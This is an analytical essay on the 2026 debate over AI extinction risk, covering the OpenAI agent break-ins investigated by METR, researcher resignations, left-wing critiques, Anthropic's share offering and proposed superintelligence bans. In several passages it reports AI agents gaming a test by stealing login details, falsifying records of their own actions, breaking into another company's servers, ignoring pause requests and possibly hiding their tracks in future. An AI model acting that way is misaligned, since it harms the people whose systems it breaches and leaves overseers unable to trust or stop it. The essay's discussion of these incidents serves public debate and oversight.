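METR's report is the best evidence of what happened in the summer, though OpenAI set its limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the later attack on its own systems, and could redact anything not already public. METR took no fee, but said it had worried while drafting the report that companies might stop inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its judgements. Pressure from OpenAI would tend to make the incident look smaller. METR exists to study dangerous AI, so a sceptic could say it has an interest in finding some, but OpenAI has accepted its count of the agents.

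### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, not fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone, a view close to the AI Now Institute's.

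Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what their developers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A company would be unlikely to advertise this shortly before selling shares to the public.

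A 10% risk over ten years is about 1 in 95 per year, roughly a hundred times the upper limit that Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power plants. Even if Hubinger's figure were fifty times too high, the risk would still exceed Starr's limit. But Hubinger was giving a personal judgement, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a better one. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", then added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

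Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it. This agreement among competitors looked suspicious to critics who already thought extinction warnings served the companies.

### Whether a model can have goals

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, made the sceptical case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). On social media he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game, but in the essay he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He thinks they are making a philosophical mistake.

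In Seymour's account, a language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs whenever somebody uses it. It has no inner life and does not persist between uses, so it has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as if it wanted something, because doing so predicts its output well. Seymour objects when they treat the supposed want as a real cause that could produce further wants. This objection applies to the usual argument for extinction risk, in which a model with a goal its designers did not intend would try to avoid being switched off, prevent changes to its goal and acquire resources.

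The thermostat example doesn't help Seymour's argument. A thermostat has no inner life, yet it will run the heating all night if somebody leaves a window open. For safety, the important question is whether a system keeps working towards a result when something gets in its way, and OpenAI's agents did. Nobody had told them to collect other people's login details or falsify records of their own actions. They did both as steps towards passing a test, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information that might help the group. This is close to the reasoning Seymour rejects, in which one unintended aim leads to others.

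There is also a practical answer to his point about persistence, since a group can pursue a project for longer than any of its members, as human organisations do. A model may remember nothing between uses, but the agents left notes for one another, and a successor to the agent that had started the message board went on to direct hundreds of others.

Seymour has a stronger case about where such goals lead. The agents were cheating on a test. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that they aimed to harm people, and getting from a stolen password to human extinction would take many steps that nobody has observed.

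Seymour has a second argument that doesn't depend on the philosophy. People ask why anyone would build a machine they think has a 10% chance of killing everybody. Seymour answers that "the risk is the justification", because conscientious developers tell themselves that less scrupulous ones will build it if they don't. He notes that OpenAI's founders used this fear as part of their case for competing with DeepMind. But Coxon made much the same complaint when he resigned. He thought researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster. This is therefore a good argument against the companies' excuse for racing, and people who believe in the danger have even more reason to use it.

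Current Affairs makes that argument in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The magazine leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but considers other catastrophic harms a clear risk and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power. Readers can therefore hold executives to their own warnings without first deciding whether the warnings are true.

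### Data centres, war and expertise

Natasha Lennard objects to extinction warnings whether or not executives believe them. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious, because executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms. In her view, presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) likewise accuses the industry of using the threat of apocalypse to misdirect both its opponents and its regulators.

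The break-ins are a simpler explanation of the timing. METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. The warnings also did not protect the companies from the argument about data centres. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress. They won after two months of headlines about extinction, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that such headlines leave people's concern about present harms largely intact. There is no sign that opposition to data centres collapsed, though it might have been stronger without the headlines.

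Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, describes a more specific way that hype causes harm. Overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and people who don't know the technology may accept its mistakes. That is a good reason to test AI in each of these uses, as Khlaaf and West recommend. But the argument applies mainly to claims that AI is reliable. A hospital manager who hears that AI agents deceive their overseers would have less reason to trust one with patients.

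Philip Ball, a science writer, was more interested in who gets treated as an expert. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had started a political panic when Nick Bostrom and others had been saying similar things for years. He complained that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. He thought the industry had spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and had come to believe it. He thought it better to challenge how such people frame the debate than to argue over their probabilities.

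Ball is right that skill in building a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation, and Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to estimate the risk supports this point. But the probabilities still matter, because a regulator can't learn how likely disaster is from a better understanding of how the industry shapes the debate. The evidence from July also doesn't depend on anyone's prestige. METR read the agents' messages and over a thousand records of their actions, and Hugging Face was a victim with no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's abilities.

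### Hype and danger together

Leigh Phillips (2026) replied to Seymour and other sceptics in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published a day after Seymour's essay. Phillips grants that the technology industry has a record of expensive nonsense, including the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But he points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. A false alarm makes people slower to respond to a true one, so it is a reason to examine the next alarm carefully.

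Phillips also thinks the critics misdescribe who is worried about AI. His examples include independent academics, whistleblowers and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has no AI model to sell but has warned about risks to the systems that banks depend on. Bailey's warning is not evidence that AI will cause extinction, and Phillips doesn't present it that way. He argues that someone can find extinction implausible and still conclude that AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics admit.

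That only partly answers Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, who had asked on social media how AI would kill "literally everyone on earth". People who predict extinction usually suggest an engineered disease or control of weapons as the means. The summer's incidents show agents getting into computers, which might be a step towards either. But neither those incidents nor evidence that AI could damage banks shows how an agent would complete the rest of the plan.

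David Futrelle, writing in *The Nation*, was less patient with the sceptics. He compared the first break-in to a cockroach in a kitchen, which usually means there are more. Several more break-ins did come to light. He conceded that OpenAI's agents did not show superhuman intelligence, but found their coordination and persistence frightening enough. He advised readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

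Garrison Lovely had already connected that fear with a familiar left-wing aim in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published on the day Coxon resigned. Lovely argues that managing existential risks will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. The essay uses "existential" loosely enough to include extreme disruption of the labour market, which may help persuade trade unionists but makes it harder to tell how seriously a reader takes extinction itself.

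Samrat X and Sharma proposed a camp for people who believe both that AI executives may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. Phillips and Futrelle show that people on the left can hold something like both beliefs. Seymour would probably say that this concedes too much to the companies. But his essay treats the people issuing the warnings as sincere, so he and Phillips disagree mostly about what AI can do.

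### What late 2026 shows about capability

Many critics have relied on the mistaken view that AI is a weak technology with strong marketing. Bender and Hanna treated AI as elaborate autocomplete, according to Phillips's summary of *The AI Con*.

OpenAI's agents found and combined several flaws that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had known about, and gained administrator-level control of computer clusters at both companies. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems in the same month that Coxon resigned. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that METR found Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because of help from AI.

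In 2022, Raji and colleagues reasonably argued that a machine has to work before anyone need fear losing control of it. The agents in the 2026 break-ins worked well enough to enter companies' servers, so they meet that condition. People may still doubt that the agents understand anything, but that doubt does little to reassure the companies.

The break-ins largely support the critics' other complaint, that AI is unreliable. OpenAI's agents already had the answers they needed, but attacked another company because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test. They also got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and too readily adopted goals from other agents. Timnit Gebru still calls these systems faulty, and she is right about that, but their ability to break into a company makes those faults more alarming.

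None of this establishes that AI will cause extinction. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards, and it eventually noticed them and started shutting down the tests. To kill everyone, an AI system would need some means of reaching people all over the world, and would have to keep operating while governments tried to stop it. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover", as Futrelle reports. It is unclear how to measure progress toward a takeover, or whether the remaining steps would be as easy. Cotra is more persuasive when she says that later groups of agents could hide their tracks better, so nobody should count on another warning this clear.

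The evidence should still change some minds about how likely extinction is. Until 2026, a sceptic could reasonably argue that AI systems were no threat to humanity, whatever their goals, because they could not get out of a test. Sceptics now need some other reason for confidence, such as the difficulty of acting in the physical world or better safeguards.

### Warnings and Anthropic's share offering

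Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon resigned. In its prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the public offering the biggest ever. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offer price. They closed 17% above it, with the company worth $1.75 trillion and Amodei's fortune up from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion.

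The warnings plainly did not frighten investors away. Whether they attracted any is much harder to establish.

Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence that extinction warnings are a sales strategy. American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and a company that leaves out a serious risk can be sued. Anthropic's has 93 pages of risks out of 335, against 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But a long list needn't have much to do with extinction. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but the list from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's list also includes Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It describes safety incidents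 as bad for business, because they could bring regulation and damage the company's name.

The founders' letter to investors is closer to what critics describe. It calls Anthropic "deeply values-driven" and says the founders started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Here the danger makes the company look more valuable, because Anthropic presents itself as part of the solution. Huamani reports that critics have objected to this.

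Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even a sincere warning can work as advertising, and points out that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the pause letter of 2023. But investors also had reasons to invest apart from the warnings. AI products became far more useful in those years, and Tangermann reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 alone.

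A better argument for the critics starts with someone choosing between Anthropic shares and government bonds. The risk of extinction gives that person no financial reason to prefer the bonds, since both would be worthless if everybody died. Only the futures in which people survive matter to the choice, and a technology powerful enough to be so dangerous might make a lot of money in them. An investor can therefore believe the warning completely and still buy, so demand for Anthropic's shares is no evidence that investors thought the danger unreal. The argument works better for shareholders than for customers, who want a product they can control. Smaller disasters are also different, because a cyberattack or a strict new law could ruin Anthropic and leave the bonds untouched.

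The limited market evidence is mixed. Lennard, who suspects that the warnings are convenient, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the week of alarm in September. Anthropic was not yet listed, so how its own shares would have moved is unknown. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that demand was strong in November and that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for ordinary investors. Yet the company was worth less than the $2 trillion that people had once expected. Tangermann mentions a scandal at Nvidia, worries about debt and the incoming Congress, any of which could have lowered the price.

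A proper test would compare companies that warn of extinction with rivals that don't, on days when a warning was the main news about AI. It would also have to separate the effects of warnings from those of actual break-ins, which might make a company look powerful but also expose it to lawsuits. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so researchers can start by checking how its share price moves the next time Amodei makes a frightening statement about AI.

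## Two progressive programmes, banning superintelligence and regulating present harms

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two progressive members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 19 October, the AI Now Institute helped host an assembly in New York whose speakers also wanted to restrain AI companies, but mostly because of what the companies are already doing.

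Both camps object to letting AI companies set their own standards. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the ban, said that voluntary promises based on firms' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate conference let signatories choose their own steps, Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute objected, "We can't trust them to grade their own homework."

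### The Sanders and Casar bill

Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. He wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. When they announced it on 3 September, Josephine Walker (2026), in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

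The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The sponsors seem to have narrowed this definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. Under that wording, the ban might have applied to a product that had just gone on sale. The later wording still leaves some doubt about which humans a system has to outperform, which matters because AI can outperform an average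 person in most subjects long before it outperforms the best experts.

The bill would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10^25 or more calculations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

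The department would have a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor the most capable models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. This last task assumes that people could still destroy a superintelligence once it existed.

Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the firm.

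The president would have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. A president who disliked regulation could end it quickly by appointing sympathetic officials and issuing lenient rules, while one who never filled the department's posts could keep it going for years. Sanders and Casar want to take decisions away from AI executives they distrust, but their bill would give many of those decisions to the president.

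Sanders and Casar object to the companies' power as well as to the danger of their products. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders says that the public, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. Casar complains that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". When they introduced the bill, Sanders said, "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Critics who don't believe AI could cause extinction could make the same complaints.

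Sanders also cited the companies' broken promises as a reason for the pause. In an August letter, he quoted earlier pledges by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop if their models became too dangerous, and accused the companies of betraying them. Companies can drop such pledges when their rivals speed up, which is a good argument for a law whether or not the danger is extinction.

### Supporters and opponents of the ban

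Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, says that superintelligence might go very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will probably end in an existential catastrophe. These endorsements are hard to explain as marketing, because both men were supporting a law that would halt their employers' most valuable work and could send colleagues to prison.

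Not everyone who fears superintelligence supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) opposed the ban outright. Its president, Daniel Castro, called it "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs high for families.

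Opponents of a pause also ask what would happen if China carried on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to pursue such agreements and use export controls, but the pause would take effect even if no agreement had been reached. Sanders thought agreement was possible because Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. That comparison supports negotiating more than it supports pausing first, since Reagan didn't disarm before he met Gorbachev.

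On the day the two sponsors made their announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

### Whether the bill covers existing models

The most damaging objection to the ban is to its treatment of "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with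 even one of these traits.

Existing models appear to have several of them. The sponsors said in September that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". OpenAI's agents had also falsified records of their own actions. Schlangen therefore concludes that the bill would outlaw AI the leading laboratories have already built.

He is probably right about the wording. Read literally, "possess" could apply to anyone who had downloaded a capable enough model, and "fund" might apply to a pension fund that bought shares in Anthropic. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. This is awkward because developers often discover that a model can deceive people only after building and testing it, when they already possess an illegal system.

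The broad ban also conflicts with the rest of the bill. If every leading model has a forbidden trait, the department would have few advanced systems to charter. One solution is to let companies remove the forbidden abilities under supervision, but finding a security flaw to repair it takes largely the same skill as finding one to break in.

Sanders and Casar could answer that the bill is meant to cover existing models. Models had just broken into several companies, and a law that exempted those models would be an odd response. Casar's promise that the bill would not pause all AI could still be true, because smaller systems would remain legal. But he should say openly that the permanent ban covers some current products, because voters who hear "superintelligence" will imagine something nobody has built yet.

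By November Casar was promoting a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He wrote "Ban RSI" on social media and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. The new bill would need a definition that sets how much AI may speed up AI research, because a company that uses AI to check its engineers' code is already speeding it up a little. Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successors, and his proposal faces the same difficulty.

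### The programme against present harms

The AI Now Institute's programme starts from companies' products and the power those companies have over other people. *Artificial Power*, the 2025 report that contains its chapter on AGI, calls for a "zero-trust" approach to AI policy. In computer security, a zero-trust network checks every user and device, even those already inside. Legislators would similarly write firm rules that never depend on a company's good faith.

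The institute wants to use antitrust law because the same few firms provide the computing power, invest in the leading AI developers and sell the finished products. A hospital or school that dislikes one company's terms may find that the alternatives run in that company's data centres. Liability rules would make companies pay when their products hurt someone. Privacy rules would limit the personal data companies can collect, leaving them less to use when setting an individual's prices or wages.

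Labour rules matter as much to the institute as any of these. Its researcher Katie Wells studies "Uber for Nursing", apps that treat hospital staff as independent contractors without an employee's protections. Even quite simple software can let an employer move the costs of a quiet night from the hospital to the nurse.

In July 2025 more than 90 organisations, including unions, environmental justice and consumer groups, launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose the Trump administration's AI plan. According to the AI Now Institute, which helped to organise them, they called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". In a statement the institute published, Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, objected to hospitals using patients as "guinea pigs for unregulated and untested AI technology". She supported AI that helps nurses care for patients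 but objected to employers using it to cut labour costs.

The People's AI Assembly was this coalition's largest gathering of 2026. The institute hosted it with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation. The speakers included Lina Khan, who had enforced antitrust law as head of the Federal Trade Commission, and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy, who called AI "capitalism's final destination". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that AI's rapid spread was not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies accountable because the federal government had abdicated.

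Such phrases can draw an audience but are too vague to write a law from. Senator Ed Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* is more specific. It groups his proposals under workers' power, children's privacy and safety, civil rights, health care, data centres and sharing the wealth from AI. Someone could vote for every item without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The two camps also interpret the 2026 break-ins differently. Sanders and Casar cite the break-ins as proof that companies are losing control of their technology. Boyan Milanov, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the *New York Times* that companies were responsible because they had not followed standard cybersecurity practice. The investigations found both poor security and models that did harmful things to complete a task. Better security would have stopped many of these attacks, but it might not contain a more capable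 model that finds flaws its developer doesn't know about.

### Data centre moratoriums

A moratorium on data centres can serve either programme. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect workers, privacy, civil rights and humanity's future. Sanders's office called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections, because companies could otherwise build there instead.

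The bill's sponsors use executives' warnings as evidence against them. *Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary, quotes Elon Musk comparing AI with "summoning the demon" and lists his fortune, then $826.6 billion, in the same sentence. It also quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Sanders uses those predictions to argue for stopping construction, which an advertiser would be unlikely to want, although someone worried about criti-hype might object to a bill that repeats companies' predictions about their own products.

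Local campaigners have more immediate reasons. Red Wine & Blue (2026), a network that organises suburban women, presented measures including temporary pauses, noise limits, protection of water supplies and an end to tax subsidies. The AI Now Institute held an event in December 2025 on using policy to stop data centre expansion. At the People's AI Assembly, Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium.

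A local moratorium may protect a town's water and electricity supply without slowing AI, because the company can build in another state. A national moratorium would do more to slow the training of new models, though companies could still use their existing data centres and find ways to train models with less computing power. Campaigners against extinction therefore have good reason to care whether a moratorium is local or national, while a local one will satisfy residents whose wells are running dry.

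### The two programmes compared

The table compares what Sanders and Casar propose, including Sanders's separate bills, with what the AI Now Institute and its allies want.

| Tool | Banning superintelligence | Regulating present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Requires a federal charter and approval before release, because a mistake might be irreversible | Puts duties on developers from the start, but is wary of licences that entrench the largest firms |
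| Model testing | Has officials look for dangerous abilities at every stage, because an escape can happen before release | Wants independent tests of each use, because a general test can't show that a hiring or medical tool is safe |
| Liability | Relies on prison and dissolution, to deter people from building the system at all | Relies on lawsuits and existing law, because the victims are identifiable and need compensation |
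| Antitrust | Leaves it out of the ban, though Sanders wants a public fund to own part of the largest companies | Makes it central, because a few firms control the computing power and the products |
| Data-centre limits | Proposes a national moratorium, to slow AI and win protections for workers | Supports state and local limits, because of bills, water, pollution and residents' lack of say |
| Bans | Prohibits superintelligence and traits that could lead to it, because nobody knows how to control it | Prohibits particular harmful uses, because the evidence of harm already exists |

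The most important difference is when the law acts. Liability applies after an injury, which would be too late to prevent extinction. People who think extinction is a serious possibility therefore want the law to require permission before development, and will accept delays to useful products. People who doubt it have less reason to accept those delays.

Antitrust could divide the two camps. Breaking up the largest companies would weaken their influence over politicians, which both camps would welcome. But it could also leave more developers racing one another, which would worry people who fear loss of control. Sanders avoids this problem by proposing public ownership. In June he introduced a bill for a national fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would give the public a share of the profits, but it might also give the government a financial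 reason to let the companies keep growing.

### Two beliefs and four positions

How far to trust AI companies and how seriously to take extinction are separate matters, and people combine their answers in four ways:

| | Gives companies considerable trust | Gives companies little trust |
|---|---|---|
| Takes extinction risk seriously | Dario Amodei | Bernie Sanders |
| Doesn't treat it as a serious concern | Donald Trump | Timnit Gebru |

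Amodei is the hardest to place, because he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution but runs a company whose founders believed they could build dangerous technology more carefully than others would. He wants the government to test his models and be able to block them. Sanders would go much further and stop him from building the next one until a new department had written its rules.

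Trump signed an accord that relies on the companies to police themselves. At the United Nations in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race that America was winning. He has given no reason to think extinction is unlikely, but in his policy he treats losing to China as the greater danger.

Gebru distrusts the companies as much as Sanders does, but she considers extinction claims overblown and would rely on existing liability law. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute holds similar views.

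Distrust leads both Gebru and Sanders to want rules that companies can't write or cancel, but which danger they think those rules should address first depends on what they believe the technology can do now and might do soon. If Gebru became convinced that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, her low opinion of Sam Altman would give her a reason to support a ban. Sanders would still have his complaints about oligarchs, jobs and data centres even if he decided that the chance was close to zero.

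The positions don't follow party lines either. Like Sanders, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, distrusts the companies and wants to slow them down. In September both men spoke at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

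### Why some critics oppose binding frontier-risk rules

Some critics who distrust AI companies object to making frontier risk the priority, even when that means opposing a law that would bind those companies. A pause on training large models would hurt the companies, and a ban on building superintelligence would do no harm if superintelligence is a fantasy. A dispute in New York City in October helps to explain the critics' objection.

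New York City Council speaker Julie Menin called a rare hearing of the whole council after the September warnings and invited AI companies to testify. The DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide by members of the Democratic Socialists of America, complained that this gave executives "the spotlight on how to regulate their own technology". It also called the council's new bills weak. It said New Yorkers did not need to imagine future harms because they were "living them right now", and urged residents to talk about police face recognition, electricity bills and software that sets prices using personal data.

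Part of this complaint is about expertise. A hearing on extinction makes engineers and executives the natural witnesses, whereas a hearing on automated firing would start with people who had lost their jobs. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute similarly tried to steer a *New York Times* discussion of AI rules from abstract risk towards harms that companies were already causing. But companies seemed reluctant to attend the New York hearing. New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026) reports that only Meta sent a representative without the threat of a subpoena, which suggests that the other companies did not want the hearing as a platform.

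Critics also worry about legislators' limited time. The socialists said the council was already considering bills that would protect residents from present harms, and feared that vaguer bills would replace them. This worry is more convincing when applied to legislators than to the public, who seem to stay concerned about present harms even after seeing headlines about extinction. But legislators can pass more than one AI law, and an alarming hearing may make them more willing to do so. The same committee also heard testimony from one of the critics, Aashna Agarwal of the AI Now Institute.

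Another reason is that frontier rules with a threshold of 10^25 calculations would cover the largest models but miss many programs that screen tenants or identify faces. A strict law could therefore bind OpenAI and do nothing for someone wrongly accused of a crime because of a much smaller system's error. If politicians then announced that they had dealt with AI, the victims might be worse off than before. This is a good reason to pass other laws as well, but not to leave the largest models unregulated.

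Some critics would object even to a perfect law on frontier AI. A statute that bans superintelligence implies that American companies might soon build it, and investors could read that as an official endorsement. This is possible, but the effect would have to be very large to outweigh a pause on the companies' main business. The objection is strongest against a law that praises the technology and requires little of its makers, and weak against a bill that could send them to prison.

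### Where the programmes overlap

Many organisations already support parts of both programmes. The American union federation AFL-CIO signed the 2023 letter that criticised the British summit for speculating about remote risks. Its technology institute later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. One of the declaration's demands is that humans remain in charge of AI, which can mean a nurse overruling a hospital's software or a government stopping a superintelligence.

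The Future of Life Institute and Encode, which campaign about catastrophic risks, have also supported action on present harms. Both signed an Economic Policy Institute statement asking Congress to protect workers from harmful uses of AI, as did several unions and Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects. Unions can accept help with a labour law without first settling the argument about extinction.

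The two sides could probably agree most easily on independent inspection. An official with access to a company's models and records could check for both dangerous abilities and discrimination, though with different tests. Whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and limits on federal preemption of state laws would also help both sides. In 2023, Gebru and the AI Now Institute asked for duties on developers from the start of development. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose such duties, though for different reasons.

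Some on the left object to the alliance. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally on 6 January 2021. It called the event an alliance with "the fascist right". Bannon's views on immigration are a more serious problem for someone whose main concern is AI surveillance of immigrants than for someone who thinks everybody might die, which may be why people who fear extinction find such alliances easier.

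### What Americans think

American public opinion gives politicians plenty of room to regulate AI. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. People may want AI to slow down because they fear extinction, or because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills.

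Concern about the environment has a clearer partisan pattern. Cappelletti reports an AP-NORC poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. That may help explain why data centres became so prominent in progressive campaigns, although many conservatives also oppose them. Juan González, who presents Democracy Now!, said the movement against data centres crosses political lines. His guest Karen Hao said technology billionaires had stopped a possible move towards federal regulation of AI.

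Fear for human survival is also widespread. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, the same share doubted the companies' efforts to prevent serious harm.

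The matching figures don't show that the same people hold both worries. If 73% of a single group held each worry, at least 46% would have to hold both, and about 53% would if the two were unrelated. Only a higher overlap would show that distrust of companies and fear for survival tend to go together. A pollster could find out by asking the same people both questions and publishing the overlap for each party.

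Even the minimum would mean that nearly half the public has both worries, as Sanders does. That makes his position less unusual among voters than it looks in the argument between AI researchers. But it takes little worry to say one is "somewhat concerned", and when Trippenbach and colleagues made Americans choose between messages about AI in 2025, jobs came first and existential risk came last. Many voters probably want politicians to prevent extinction but would rather hear them talk about jobs.
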